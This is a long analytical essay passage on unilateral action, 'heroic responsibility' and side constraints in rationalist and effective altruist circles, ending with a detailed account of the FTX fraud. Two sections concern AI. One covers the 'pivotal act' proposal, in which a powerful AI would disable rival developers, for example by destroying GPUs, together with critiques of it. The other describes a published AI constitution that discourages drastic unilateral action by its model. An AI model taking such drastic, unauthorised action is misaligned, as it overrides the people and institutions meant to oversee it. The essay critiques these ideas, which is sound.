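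Levin, Peck and Ivanov (2015) studied Dutch auctions, in which the price starts high and falls until somebody accepts it. Participants corrected more for the winner's curse if they had better reasoning skills or could watch the price fall on a running clock. As the clock runs, bidders can see that nobody else has yet valued the object highly enough to accept. Someone thinking of acting alone could similarly ask how long other people have had the same opportunity without taking it.

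Bidders compete for a prize, whereas people in a unilateralist situation may not care who acts. But participants in *It Only Takes One*, which tested unilateral decisions directly, usually made the same mistake as bidders.

### Experts with months to decide

In larger groups, bystanders became more hesitant and bidders became bolder. One likely reason is that bystanders can leave the burden of helping to someone else, while bidders may lose the prize if they hold back. People working on AI can face either situation. An employee who reports a danger may lose their job, and can hope that a colleague will speak first. A founder who waits may lose the market to a rival. If the experimental pattern carries over, a community that gives them the same advice will mislead one of them, because the employee needs encouragement to act and the founder needs a warning.

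Experts also have time that Darley and Latané's students lacked. They can spend a week asking whether anybody is already working on a problem, which removes the uncertainty that the intercom was designed to create. Physicists who feared that even asking would spread a dangerous idea, as Rotblat did in 1939, were closer to the students' position. But time may help less than it seems. No student who had waited three minutes reported the seizure, and an expert can also remain undecided until the opportunity has passed.

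The error rates in these experiments don't transfer to the rationalist and effective altruist communities. Asch knew which line was the right length, so he could count it as a mistake whenever a participant gave in to the majority. Nobody can check views on the risks of AI that way, and the majority may be right about them. Franzen and Mader's participants were also strangers, and it is still unclear whether friends put more pressure on a dissenter or tolerate one better. Colleagues who share an employer or a funder have more to lose by disagreeing than student participants do.

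The effect of an ally is more likely to carry over, since a doubtful employee can look for one other person who shares the doubt. But it complicates requiring people to find a partner before they act unilaterally. Asch's participants were more willing to disagree with the majority even when the other dissenter was plainly wrong, so a partner may give someone courage without checking their judgment. Asking for the partner's opinion before revealing your own is safer.

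Committee members can face the same problem as bystanders. *A rationale for unanimity in committees* analyses members who can suffer personally for voting a certain way. Under majority rule they can leave that vote to others, because one vote seldom decides the result. Requiring unanimity makes each member responsible for the decision, but it can give the most pessimistic member a veto.

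## Rules proposed for combining initiative with restraint

Rationalists and effective altruists have proposed several rules that could encourage hesitant employees while still restraining overconfident founders. Yudkowsky proposed the oldest of these about three years before he wrote Harry's speech about heroic responsibility.

### Side constraints

In *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), Yudkowsky asks how people should behave if their brains mislead them in a predictable direction. He thinks evolution has made human brains do this about power. Some of our ancestors sincerely believed they should replace a corrupt leader for the good of the tribe, then used the position for themselves and left more descendants. People today may therefore feel most righteous when they are about to do something selfish. Yudkowsky calls this running on "corrupted hardware". On his view, feeling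 that everyone would benefit from your taking charge is poor evidence that they would.

He proposes ruling out the acts that the bias favours. His rule is that people should not cheat to seize power for the good of the tribe, even when they are convinced that the tribe would gain. He applies the same reasoning to murder, and mentions that he doesn't rob banks to fund his altruistic projects. He still regards this as consequentialism, because he justifies the rule by the terrible results people get when they let the end justify the means. He would not impose it on a society of AIs that made accurate estimates and were not prone to being corrupted by power. One commenter replied that corrupted humans would be programming those AIs.

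Yudkowsky gave a second reason in *Ethical Injunctions*, published the same year. Some kinds of action usually seem to work but occasionally go disastrously wrong, for reasons nobody had considered. A fraud for a good cause might turn out well, just as a lottery ticket might win, but the person considering it can't know that in advance.

Suppose fraud would be for the best in one case out of 1,000. Someone always recognises that case, but also wrongly sees a justification in 2 per cent of the others. That makes about 20 false alarms for every real case, so when fraud seems justified to this person, it is justified only about 5 per cent of the time. The figures are invented, but they show how someone with generally good judgement can be wrong almost every time they decide to break a rule.

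With the same figures, though, breaking the rule would still be worthwhile if the real case did more than 20 times as much good as each false alarm did harm. A commenter asked Yudkowsky what happens when the stakes are higher, such as when killing one person would save 500. People who believe that humanity's survival is at stake can nearly always claim a ratio above 20.

Yudkowsky answers that you shouldn't redo the calculation, since the same unreliable brain would be doing it. He also noticed that people who think they are smarter than their ethics always argue for less strictness, whereas his own ethics had become much stricter than what he was taught.

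Yudkowsky still hesitated to make the rules absolute. During the Second World War, Knut Haukelid and three others boarded a Norwegian ferry to sink it because it was carrying heavy water for Germany's nuclear programme. A watchman found them, but agreed to overlook their presence when Haukelid told him they were escaping the Gestapo. Haukelid thought about warning him, decided that this might endanger the mission, and shook his hand instead. Eighteen people died when the ferry sank. Yudkowsky's example of an injunction is never to murder an innocent person who has helped you, and he thought Germany very likely wouldn't have built a bomb anyway. Yet he wrote of the sinking, "I can't say a word against it." If this case is an exception, the injunction no longer settles whether similar cases are exceptions too.

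In the 2025 discussion, the version of heroic responsibility that keeps to moral rules also forbade dishonest reasoning and included recognising when to give up. A defender supported this version with quotations from Yudkowsky's fiction, including one about a character whose principles are "not for sale at the price point of failure". Another of the quotations supports it less well, because it describes the headmaster Dumbledore as someone who in an emergency would do what was right whatever the consequences for himself, "even if it meant breaking your bounds".

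The combined ideal is safer than Harry's, but it differs slightly from the one in his speech. Harry accepts no excuses, while a person who keeps side constraints will sometimes need to say, "I could only have succeeded by lying", and let the bad outcome happen. The constraints also fail to rule out many harmful acts. Thomas Austin committed no murder, theft or fraud when he released rabbits in Australia, and neither would a scientist who published a dangerous discovery. Most of the situations Bostrom and colleagues worry about involve acts that no ordinary moral rule forbids.

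### Integrity

Side constraints are more useful if other people can rely on them. *Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints* (2022) illustrates this with two surgeons in a city that is short of organs for transplant. Andrew would never kill a patient for their organs because he finds murder almost unthinkable. Bob would never do it either, but because the killing might be discovered and damage both him and the reputation of consequentialism. Most people would choose Andrew as their surgeon, since Bob would have a reason to kill if he ever concluded, rightly or wrongly, that nobody would find out.

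The post therefore recommends that people like Bob acquire a real aversion to murder, since they benefit from being trusted. A commenter asked why Bob shouldn't just pretend. Others answered that people can partly read each other's motives, and that some reactions, such as anger at being lied to, may be hard to fake. But a consequentialist can be sincerely angry about the harm a lie does, so anger is weak evidence of a person's motives. It is also unclear how Bob would acquire the aversion. One commenter compared his problem to Pascal's wager, in which becoming convinced that believing in God would be useful doesn't produce the belief.

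In *Integrity for consequentialists* (2016), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggests a method he uses himself. He compares the consequences of his options, but pretends that choosing one causes everyone to know that he is the kind of person who would choose it. If he is tempted to share a friend's secret, he considers what would have happened if the friend had known in advance that he would share it. The friend would probably never have told him, and he would usually lose more from that than he could gain by talking.

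His rule is more flexible than a promise never to lie. If refusing to answer would give away a secret, he will probably lie. He considers breaking his word bad, often very bad, but thinks other considerations can outweigh it. He found firm rules about promises too demanding, because the people he knew who took promises most seriously hardly ever made any. He also thought such rules achieved too little, since an ally who follows only the literal words of an agreement is not much better than one with no scruples.

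One objection is that other people often won't find out. Christiano replied that they tend to react more strongly to misconduct that was hard to detect. Suppose Alice has a 50 per cent chance of catching Bob in one kind of betrayal and a 5 per cent chance of catching him in another. To discourage both equally, she has to make the penalty for the second ten times as large, so that Bob's expected penalty is the same for each. People don't set penalties this exactly, but they do tend to think worse of someone who cheated when nobody seemed to be looking.

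The rule is useful to an employee of an AI company who is thinking of leaking information. If the company had known that this person would reveal its trade secrets, it wouldn't have hired them, and they would have lost any chance to make its products safer. If it had known that they would report a skipped safety test, it might have run the test, though it might instead have kept test results away from them. Being known as someone who leaks trade secrets would therefore make it harder for the employee to improve safety, while being known as someone who reports skipped tests might make it easier. A strict rule of confidentiality treats the two leaks alike.

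A person applying the rule has to imagine how others would react, and may expect a more favorable reaction than they would actually have. A founder who is convinced that his company will save humanity will probably imagine that the public approves. A critic of the post argued that people judge integrity by ordinary standards, not by a consequentialist's definition. For example, we tell friends that we will be there for them whatever happens, and they would trust us less if we listed the exceptions. Christiano answered that saying this is straightforward if you mean what your friend will take it to mean.

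Six years later he still broadly endorsed the rule but was less sure of the reasoning behind it. He suspected that his attempts to justify every moral norm by its consequences had involved some motivated thinking. He had also been willing to retaliate by harming people who wronged him expecting to get away with it. Now he was mostly unwilling to harm them unless they had accepted the penalty beforehand, for example in a contract.

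### Considerateness and the objections of a minority

80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* describes four harms from breaking a norm such as honesty: the person loses standing in their own community, its members trust each other less, outsiders think worse of it, and trust in society as a whole declines a little. Anyone who shares the community's aims should care about all four, not only the first as a selfish person would, so effective altruists have reason to be more honest and helpful than is usual. This applies the argument of the Centre for Effective Altruism's 2017 paper on considerateness to a whole community. By this reasoning, effective altruists must not exaggerate the case for a charity to raise more money, even if the charity is excellent.

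80,000 Hours supports the advice with Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments of 1980, in which programs repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with each other or cheat. The highest-scoring program began by cooperating and then copied its opponent's previous move. It never outscored the opponent it was playing, but it gained more from cooperation than its rivals gained from cheating. People who cheat also risk that others they haven't met yet will hear about it.

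These results depend on people continuing to deal with one another. Someone who expects an AI catastrophe within two years has less reason to protect a reputation that takes ten years to pay off, and may see a single irreversible act as the last round of the game. The argument for considerateness is therefore least persuasive to the people who feel most desperate. But their forecast could be wrong, and the rest of the community would then have to live with what they did.

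For risky projects, 80,000 Hours recommends discussing the plan with other informed people in the field and trying to agree on its value. If a significant minority still thinks the plan would do significant harm, it recommends dropping the plan. People who merely think the plan is useless don't count toward that minority, since some people will always be unexcited by it.

This distinction matters a great deal in the model of the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten people estimate a project's value with independent errors of about one unit, and three objectors are enough to stop it. In the last row, people count as objectors only if they estimate the project's value at less than −1.

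| Rule | A project worth −1 goes ahead | A project worth +1 goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who likes the project may start it | 82% | over 99% |
| Three people who think it does more harm than good can stop it | under 1% | 80% |
| Three people who think it does serious harm can stop it | 5% | over 99% |

If the group counts only fears of serious harm, it keeps nearly all of the good projects and still stops most of the bad ones, whereas counting every unfavourable opinion loses a fifth of the good projects. The rule works less well if the ten people share the same mistakes, and 80,000 Hours leaves the reader to decide who is informed and how large a minority is significant.

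The procedure also treats doing nothing as the safe choice. An employee who wants to warn the public about a dangerous product will easily find colleagues who expect the warning to do serious harm. If their objections are enough to stop the warning, the product goes on sale, even though nobody applied the same test to selling it. The procedure works better for starting something new than for stopping something already under way.

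80,000 Hours allows exceptions to cooperative norms and mentions civil disobedience as a possible one. It says that someone who breaks such a norm needs stronger evidence than usual, and should probably have tried the alternatives systematically first. It also expects its warnings to most affect cautious people, who need them least. To limit this, it points out that the risk varies by field. Global health is relatively safe because the field is large and established and its results are often measurable, while AI policy may be the riskiest field 80,000 Hours recommends.

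Hornbein listed Ignaz Semmelweis among the people who were right to defy their colleagues, but 80,000 Hours draws a different lesson from his story. When Semmelweis introduced hand-washing in 1847, his colleagues were willing to go along with it at first, and infections on his unit fell sharply. After a series of miscommunications and political conflicts in the hospital system, Semmelweis was demoted, the other doctors stopped washing their hands, and thousands more patients died over the following decades. He needed to act on an unpopular idea, but he also needed his colleagues to keep up the practice. We can only guess whether better manners would have been enough to persuade them.

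### Inform, monitor, escalate

Unlike these rules, a plan that a commenter proposed for Harry in 2014 specifies what a worried person should do first. Harry would inform McGonagall, monitor the situation, and escalate if the bullying continued. The commenter based the plan on subsidiarity, the principle that the people best placed to deal with a problem should do so, while those further away support them and step in only if they can't. McGonagall has more authority than Harry and could keep preventing bullying after he leaves the school. Telling her also gives her a chance to correct him if he has misread the situation.

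Suppose an employee of an AI company learns, ten days before a new model is due out, that nobody has run one of its safety tests. The employee should first ask the person who owns the test, since another team may have run it under a different name. If the test was skipped, the employee tells the head of testing in writing and asks for a completion date. On that date the employee checks for the results, since a promise to run the test doesn't show that it was run. If there are no results, the employee goes to the head of safety, and after that to the chief executive or the board.

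If each manager takes four days to respond, the company will release the model before the third one answers. The employee should therefore set shorter deadlines based on the release date, or inform two people at once. The commenter considered something similar for Harry, who could have told the prefects as well as McGonagall. If several colleagues know about the test, each should check that one of them has reported it. Otherwise they may all wait for each other, like the students who heard the seizure over the intercom.

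Someone following the plan may not go public on the first day, or send one email and forget about it. A defender of heroic responsibility called the plan "an excellent example" of the ideal. The commenter disagreed, because Harry's speech contains nothing about whose turn it is to act. They disagreed about the name, but both thought the plan was better than what Harry did. Anxious people can also use the plan to tell when they may leave a problem to somebody else.

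The plan works best when the people in charge don't know about the problem, and less well when they know and don't care. The commenter warned that you can't rely on an organisation to act against one of its own members unless that person has low status or has gone against its leaders' wishes. If the chief executive skipped the test to meet the release date, every manager the employee approaches works for the person responsible. The board may still help, if it is independent and the employee can reach it. If it doesn't, the plan needs an outside authority with the power to intervene, which may not exist for a new technology.

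The company Anthropic wants its AI model, Claude, to stay close to the first of these steps. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for Claude, which describes the values and behaviour it is trying to train into the model. Anthropic mostly prefers broad principles to mechanical rules because, it says, Claude has to use good judgement in situations nobody foresaw (Fortune 2026). On drastic action, however, it wants Claude to strongly prefer conventional behaviour. If Claude comes across apparent wrongdoing, it should raise its concerns or decline to continue, and for now it should basically rule out reporting anyone to outsiders without authorisation. Anthropic's reasons are that Claude often has little context, can't always check what it is told or take time to consult anyone, and may be the target of a deception meant to provoke it into acting. Copies of the model also tend to make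 the same mistake in many conversations at once. Anthropic expects to give Claude more independence as trust grows. It admits that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. Carlsmith, who helped to write it, notes in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* (2026) that it covers only the company's main production models, and he thinks of it more as a guide to raising the model than as a law.

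### Pivotal acts

Escalation assumes that somebody higher up can solve the problem. For years Yudkowsky believed that nobody could stop the development of dangerous AI in time. He expected that once one group could build an AI powerful enough to destroy humanity, others could do so within months or a few years, and one of them would lose control of it. He concluded that the first group to build such an AI safely would have to use it for a "pivotal act" that stopped everyone else. His usual example was destroying the world's graphics processors, the chips on which most AI runs. He said he meant this to illustrate how much power the act would require, and that it was not his actual plan.

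The reasoning starts from a situation in which any one of many developers can unilaterally cause a disaster, but the proposed solution is also unilateral. The group would act on its own estimates of the danger and of its AI's safety, and if either estimate made the plan look better than it was, nobody could reverse the result.

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, objected in April 2022 that planning a pivotal act does harm long before anyone can carry it out. Other developers and governments who hear of the plan have good reason to see the group as a threat and race against it. Inside the group, people have to trust colleagues who are comfortable forcing their will on the rest of the world. This objection applies much the same test as Christiano's to a research group instead of an individual, and the group fails. Critch also thought the argument for a pivotal act overlooked the possibility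 that a group with such a powerful AI could use it to show everyone how dangerous the technology was, and leave governments to regulate the other developers.

Defenders of the idea doubted that governments would respond quickly or competently enough, and saw the response to Covid-19 as a bad sign. In his June 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky added that nobody had found a milder act that would work. He thought an AI too weak to be dangerous would also be too weak to stop the next developer.

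If Yudkowsky was right about governments, Critch's alternative would fail. But that wouldn't make the pivotal act a good plan, because its success also depends on the group having a safe AI and using it well. Yudkowsky has since campaigned for an international agreement to halt the development of more powerful AI. He now relies on governments to stop it, which removes the most objectionable part of the earlier plan.

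### Limiting the ideal or dropping it

In 2025, Wei Dai used this history to argue against heroic responsibility. He pointed out that Yudkowsky, who invented the ideal, was also the first to propose building a friendly AI that would take over the world and make it safe. If Yudkowsky had misapplied it, Wei Dai wanted a post-mortem explaining how, and how others could avoid the same mistake. He suspected that they couldn't, because the desire for status and power is too deep-seated for a warning to overcome.

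The safeguards he wanted to protect, such as boards, courts and informed consent, depend partly on social pressure. People can usually condemn an executive just for defying a board. But if they admire those who do whatever the job takes, they first have to show that the executive was wrong about the job.

Another participant, also unsure about the ideal, suggested keeping it but adding a rule that people should avoid acts that some notable group would regard as doing much more harm than good overall. The rule would forbid a pivotal act, since many governments and companies would see it that way. It would have allowed E. D. Morel to expose the arms trade with the Congo, unless the people who profited from the trade count as a notable group. They could have claimed, perhaps sincerely, that ending it would be a disaster for everyone. The same problem arises with any reform that a powerful minority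 opposes. The participant conceded that the rule might be too subtle in practice.

Wei Dai replied that nobody had tried it. Boards and courts are imperfect, but they already exist, and he thought it irresponsible to weaken them before anyone had shown that an individual's self-imposed limit works better. The other participant doubted that these institutions were making much difference to the development of AI. If so, the ideal would do less harm by weakening them there. But their lack of influence would also be a reason to strengthen them, which is harder in a community that admires people for going around them.

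Others defended the ideal by separating responsibility from the pursuit of power. According to one participant, people motivated by responsibility turn down money and prestige that don't help with their problem, and keep working on it after most others would have given up. People who want power instead switch to whichever cause is fashionable and cooperate with whoever has influence at the time. The same participant recommended seeking "constrained" power, which is useful for only one purpose. An engineer in charge of a missile-warning system has this kind of power, while a billionaire can buy almost anything and therefore attracts people who want to manipulate him.

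The advice about constrained power is practical, and it would lead many people away from founding a large company and towards inventing or investigating something. The signs are less useful, because they take years to appear, and by then the person may be too powerful to stop. Wei Dai asked whether the difference matters if power corrupts most people whatever their motives. The participant didn't believe that power corrupts most people, and named Francis Bacon, James Watt and Stanislav Petrov as influential people who had not been corrupted. These examples were hand-picked, and Petrov's is a weak test because he had control of a warning system for only one night.

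Neither side could say how many people the ideal has led to do something useful, or how many it has led to break a rule that was protecting others. Wei Dai's argument about how the idea spreads is better supported. Yudkowsky set out his side constraints in blog posts in 2008, but Harry's speech appears without them in a popular novel. Many LessWrong users found the site through the novel, so they probably read "no matter what" before they read any of the constraints.

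## The collapse of FTX and the argument over caution that followed

Effective altruists arguing about whether heroic responsibility does more good than harm usually end up discussing Sam Bankman-Fried. He was a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when William MacAskill interested him in "earning to give", taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income. He joined a Wall Street trading firm, worked briefly for the Centre for Effective Altruism, and in 2017 founded Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm that hired many effective altruists. Two years later he founded the exchange FTX. In early 2022 his foundation opened the Future Fund, with MacAskill as an adviser. Within months the fund had promised more than $160 million in grants, many of them for work on AI and pandemics.

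### How FTX used its customers' money

Bankman-Fried assured customers who traded cryptocurrency on FTX that their deposits were safe. But according to Judge Parker's ruling on his appeal, *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (2026), the jury heard that some of the money customers thought they were sending to FTX went into Alameda's bank account. Gary Wang, who co-founded FTX, testified that he and Bankman-Fried had built special privileges for Alameda into the exchange's code, including a $65 billion line of credit. Alameda's net assets fell from more than $40 billion in late 2021 to about $10 billion in June 2022, and its lenders asked for some of their loans back. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda by then, testified that Bankman-Fried told her to repay them with FTX customers' deposits and to send one lender a false balance sheet.

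On 2 November 2022 a news site published a version of Alameda's balance sheet. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, FTX couldn't pay them, and it filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. The trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, found that customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion, according to *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (Neumeister, 2026).

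A jury convicted Bankman-Fried in 2023 on all seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. In March 2024 Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit about $11 billion. White reports in *25 years for Sam Bankman-Fried* that Kaplan also found Bankman-Fried had committed perjury, for instance by claiming he didn't know until the autumn of 2022 that Alameda had spent customers' deposits.

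The appeal court upheld Bankman-Fried's conviction, sentence and forfeiture on 12 June 2026. He applied for a presidential pardon that week, ABC News reported in *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026). In September he asked the Supreme Court to take the case. The government's response was due on 16 November, and in late October the court had set no date for deciding whether to hear the case, according to EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026). Bankman-Fried still says he is innocent and calls the collapse a run on the bank.

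Bankman-Fried's main argument on appeal was that his investments were sound and everyone would have got their money back. Many customers did. Including a distribution scheduled for July 2026, the bankruptcy estate's payments came to 105 per cent of customers' approved claims. Some of the money came from Alameda's $500 million investment in Anthropic, which had risen sharply in value. But the estate valued claims at November 2022 prices, so customers who had held cryptocurrency missed the later rise, and they waited years for the cash.

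The courts held that none of this mattered. Parker said customers were defrauded as soon as the money moved, "regardless of how strongly he believed he might later return the money". Kaplan compared Bankman-Fried to a thief who takes his loot to Las Vegas, wins, and asks for a shorter sentence because he can now pay his victims back. Someone who judges acts by their estimated results could reach the same verdict, since a lucky win is little evidence that the bet was wise. But they would have to estimate those results honestly, whereas the law forbids taking the money whatever the estimate.

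### Double or nothing at 51 per cent

In March 2022, eight months before the collapse, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried whether he would play a game with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49 per cent chance of making everything disappear. Cowen also asked whether he would keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried said yes, with some caveats, such as that the new Earth had to be as valuable as the old one. When Cowen suggested that he would end up with nothing, Bankman-Fried answered that he might instead end up with something enormously valuable.

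Each round multiplies the expected value by 1.02, because a 51 per cent chance of two Earths is worth 1.02 Earths on average. Each round also nearly halves the chance of having anything left.

| Rounds played | Chance that anything is left | Earths if every round is won | Expected number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 20 | about 1 in 700,000 | 1,048,576 | 1.49 |

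After ten rounds, the expected value is up 22 per cent, but the chance that anything still exists is about one in 840. Someone who cares only about expected value should always play another round, and so would keep playing until everything is gone.

Few people would want to follow that advice, and consequentialists have good reasons to reject it too. The calculation assumes that the second Earth is worth as much as the first. A donor offered the same odds on $1 billion should refuse even a single round if the second billion would do less than about 96 per cent as much good as the first. Charities usually fund their best opportunities first, so the second billion is unlikely to do that much good. In 2020 Bankman-Fried argued on Twitter that he should bet more aggressively than standard formulas advise, because he planned to give the money away and the good it did would grow almost in proportion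 to the amount. That may be true of a donor with $100,000, but it is much less plausible for one whose fortune makes up a large share of the money in a small field.

The calculation also assumes that the player knows the odds. If the true chance of winning is 49 per cent, ten rounds lower the expected value by 18 per cent instead of raising it by 22. Nobody can estimate the prospects of a new company, or of a plan to save the world, to within two percentage points. Naive consequentialism leaves out this kind of error, which is dangerous when, as in this game, a single loss is final.

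The game is a much poorer guide to fraud. Bankman-Fried was answering a philosophical puzzle, and plenty of people give alarming answers to puzzles without stealing anything. He could have held the same view of risk and gambled only his own money and that of lenders who knew what he was doing. He could also have invested cautiously and still stolen from his customers. The fraud depended on lies, which are not part of the puzzle.

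Kaplan nevertheless thought the two were connected. At the sentencing he cited Ellison's testimony that Bankman-Fried would flip a coin that destroyed the world on tails, as long as heads made the world twice as good. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that Kaplan thought Bankman-Fried ran his companies the same way, "betting on expected value" and weighing the chance of getting caught against the possible gains. If Bankman-Fried did reason this way, he was again making the same bet many times, because a fraudster has to avoid exposure every month. If the chance of exposure is 3 per cent a month, he is more likely than not to be caught within two years.

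### An ideal, greed or ordinary fraud

The best evidence that moral ideas shaped Bankman-Fried's conduct comes from Ellison. She told the jury that he called himself a utilitarian, someone who tries to produce the most wellbeing overall, and that he didn't think rules against lying and stealing fitted into that view. She said working for him had made her "more willing to do things like lie and steal". She was testifying under a cooperation agreement, which gave her a reason to blame him. But her account fits the interviews he gave before the collapse, and his own lawyer described him in similar terms. Marc Mukasey told the court that Bankman-Fried's mistakes came from a desire to do the most good, not from greed, and that he made decisions "with math in his head", according to Axios' *It haunts me every day* (2024).

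The prosecutor, Nicolas Roos, replied that if Bankman-Fried "thought the mathematics would justify it, he would do it again". Patients could say the same of Bob, the surgeon who refrains from killing them only because someone might find out. A good motive didn't reassure Roos, because Bankman-Fried would still have it when the next opportunity came.

Bankman-Fried's spending is harder to reconcile with a pure wish to do good. Customers' deposits paid for political contributions, real estate, investments, Alameda's losses and what Parker calls a lavish lifestyle. Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering, often complained to him about the sums going to celebrities and stadiums. Kaplan rejected the claim of altruism and said that Bankman-Fried "wanted to be a hugely political influence in his country" (Fortune, 2024). Bankman-Fried had spent more than $93 million on political donations and once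 put his chance of becoming president at 5 per cent.

The political spending doesn't settle the matter, though, because someone who wants to prevent pandemics may buy influence, and so may someone who simply likes having it. Hoffman warned that outsiders can't tell the two apart. If Yudkowsky is right about corrupted hardware, the person buying influence may not be able to either.

Bankman-Fried blamed poor controls. He testified that by far his biggest mistake was having no dedicated risk management team and no chief risk officer. FTX did lack checks, and better ones might have caught the problem earlier. But weak controls explain little about why he committed the fraud, even if they explain how it could continue. The secret credit line had to be built deliberately. Singh testified that Bankman-Fried had him falsify and backdate revenue figures. FTX's general counsel, Can Sun, testified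 that Bankman-Fried asked him for legal justifications for the missing funds and was "not surprised at all" to hear that the facts didn't support any.

Much of the story also makes sense without philosophy. A trading firm lost money, its lenders wanted repayment, and the owner used customers' deposits to hide the shortfall while he waited for prices to recover. People who have never heard of expected value commit the same kind of fraud. The Nation's *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Hallucinations of Grandeur* blames Bankman-Fried's high opinion of himself, and the investors and celebrities who encouraged it.

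These explanations are compatible, and a single case can't separate them. Ideals about doing good probably made Bankman-Fried more willing to take enormous risks and gave talented people a reason to work for him and trust him. They may also have made it easier for him to excuse himself. It is less likely that he would have stayed honest without those ideals, and the trial could not have shown that. He did not describe what he was doing as heroic responsibility. He fits the "no matter what" part of Harry's speech better than the part about having no excuses, because in court he blamed the lack of a risk officer, and at his sentencing he described the decision to declare bankruptcy as his mistake.

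Bankman-Fried's colleagues deserve more attention than they usually get in this argument. Singh said he wanted to resign when he realised that he was taking part in "something heinously criminal", but he stayed, and he had signed blank cheques that helped to conceal where political donations came from. Ellison and Wang also knew that customers hadn't agreed to any of this. If one of them had gone to a regulator in the summer of 2022, the losses might have been smaller. They deferred in action to a founder who was wrong, so the collapse is a warning about obedience as well as boldness. It isn't really an example of the unilateralist's curse, because Bankman-Fried lied to the customers, so they never got to make an estimate of their own.

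### Karnofsky's warning and MacAskill's response

Two months before the collapse, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, had posted an essay on the EA Forum called "EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous". He argued that people who try to maximize one thing tend to sacrifice everything else for it. This is especially dangerous when the thing is "good", which effective altruists can't reliably define or measure and disagree about among themselves. He thought most of them avoided the danger in practice because they were moderate people who also cared about ordinary decency. But he thought this moderation came from the people themselves and not from effective altruism's core idea, which might weaken it.

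MacAskill responded to the collapse on Twitter on 11 November 2022, a day after he and the rest of the Future Fund's team resigned. He wrote that if Bankman-Fried had misused customers' money, he had betrayed the principles of effective altruism. MacAskill said the community had stressed honesty and respect for common-sense moral constraints for years, and that Bankman-Fried must have thought himself above them if he had misused the money. He quoted passages from his own books and other community writings to show that they had rejected the idea that good ends justify harmful means.

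The quotations were accurate, and his definition of effective altruism does include side constraints. But Karnofsky's essay raises a problem for this defence. If the central idea is to do the most good and the constraints are added to it, some followers will adopt the idea without the constraints. Readers of Harry's speech who never saw Yudkowsky's constraints had already done much the same. The members of a movement can predict the common misreadings of its ideas, though they aren't to blame for every misreading.

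After the trial, MacAskill became more doubtful that a calculation lay behind the fraud. In 2024 he cited Eugene Soltes, a Harvard professor who interviewed dozens of white-collar criminals and found that most had not carefully weighed costs against benefits before breaking the law. If Bankman-Fried was like them, a better theory of expected value would not have stopped him, because he wasn't using one when he took the money. Rules and outside checks might have stopped him, such as having an independent custodian hold customers' deposits, because they don't depend on the founder reasoning well.

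Leaders were also criticized for how they had handled earlier warnings about Bankman-Fried. In 2018 a group of Alameda's staff quit after a dispute over how he ran the firm. *Time* magazine reported in March 2023 that some of them had warned senior figures in the movement, including MacAskill, that Bankman-Fried was dishonest and reckless. The warnings concerned his character and management, and none predicted a fraud on FTX's customers, since FTX did not yet exist. Even so, several people heard something worrying and none of them pursued it to a conclusion. Telling others, monitoring him and escalating the concerns would have taken little effort, and it would have been useful before the movement accepted his money and let him benefit from its reputation. Trust in the movement's leaders fell in later surveys.

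### Reclaiming heroic responsibility

Many effective altruists concluded from FTX's collapse that they should be more careful. In a talk to organisers of university groups, kuhanj argued that they had overcorrected. Kuhanj said FTX had caused "unbelievable damage" by acting unethically, unilaterally and recklessly, but thought the community had rejected good things along with the bad, and now worried too much about mistakes in execution and too little about missed opportunities. Kuhanj wanted effective altruists to take up heroic responsibility again, within limits that included non-violence and hard constraints on the pursuit of expected value.

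Kuhanj based the case for more ambitious work on current trends. People kill more than 70 billion land animals a year for food, and meat-eating in rich countries shows no sign of decline. By the estimates kuhanj cited, between 300 and 1,000 people work on AI for each person working on its safety. If the future looks bad by default, small improvements won't be enough, and somebody has to attempt larger ones. Kuhanj also objected to people being so cautious about their careers that they stop calling themselves effective altruists. Each person may gain a little from keeping quiet, but outsiders then conclude that the group has something to hide.

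Kuhanj drew inspiration from *Strangers Drowning*, Larissa MacFarquhar's book about people who give up almost everything for others. MacFarquhar compares their lives to wartime, when duty expands and people make sacrifices for strangers that would seem bizarre in peacetime. The comparison describes the motive well, but war also loosens rules, as it did for the men who sank the Norwegian ferry, and a person who feels permanently at war may find constraints harder to keep. Kuhanj's limits would have ruled out what FTX did, but FTX gives some reason to worry that people who feel that much urgency won't keep to such limits.

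Rohin Shah, who works on the safety of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, told kuhanj that the ideal had a poor track record even leaving FTX aside. Shah admitted that he often takes on the mindset himself. He thought that someone with good enough judgement could in principle hold the ideal without overreaching, cutting corners or neglecting ordinary work, but that people's judgement is too poor for this, so it is safer not to adopt the ideal at all. FTX fits his description quite well, since its founder said that nobody there had the dull job of managing risk.

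Kuhanj thought harms of omission were larger but less visible, citing billionaires who could reduce poverty but don't, and well-off people who follow conventional wisdom and never question how society treats animals. Shah's worry about bets with tiny chances of success also seemed backwards to kuhanj, who thought effective altruists more often choose a safe option over a riskier one with a higher expected value. Kuhanj conceded one strong counterexample, AI safety, though even there many people might have joined for the intellectual interest or the status.

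In an exchange included in *All of Rohin Shah's Comments + Replies*, Shah limited his claim to advice for effective altruists. The commenter kuhanj called this a fair point, but suspected that most people who use the label don't put much weight on impact when they choose a career or a charity. By then the dispute had narrowed to the audience for the advice, with Shah thinking of the committed minority who already work weekends and kuhanj of everyone else.

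The argument from omission is factually correct but weaker as a defence of the ideal. Billionaires' neglect of poverty is a huge loss, though a speech to student organisers won't do much to reduce it. Judging the speech's effect requires comparing what listeners do after hearing it with what they would have done anyway, and nobody has measured that difference.

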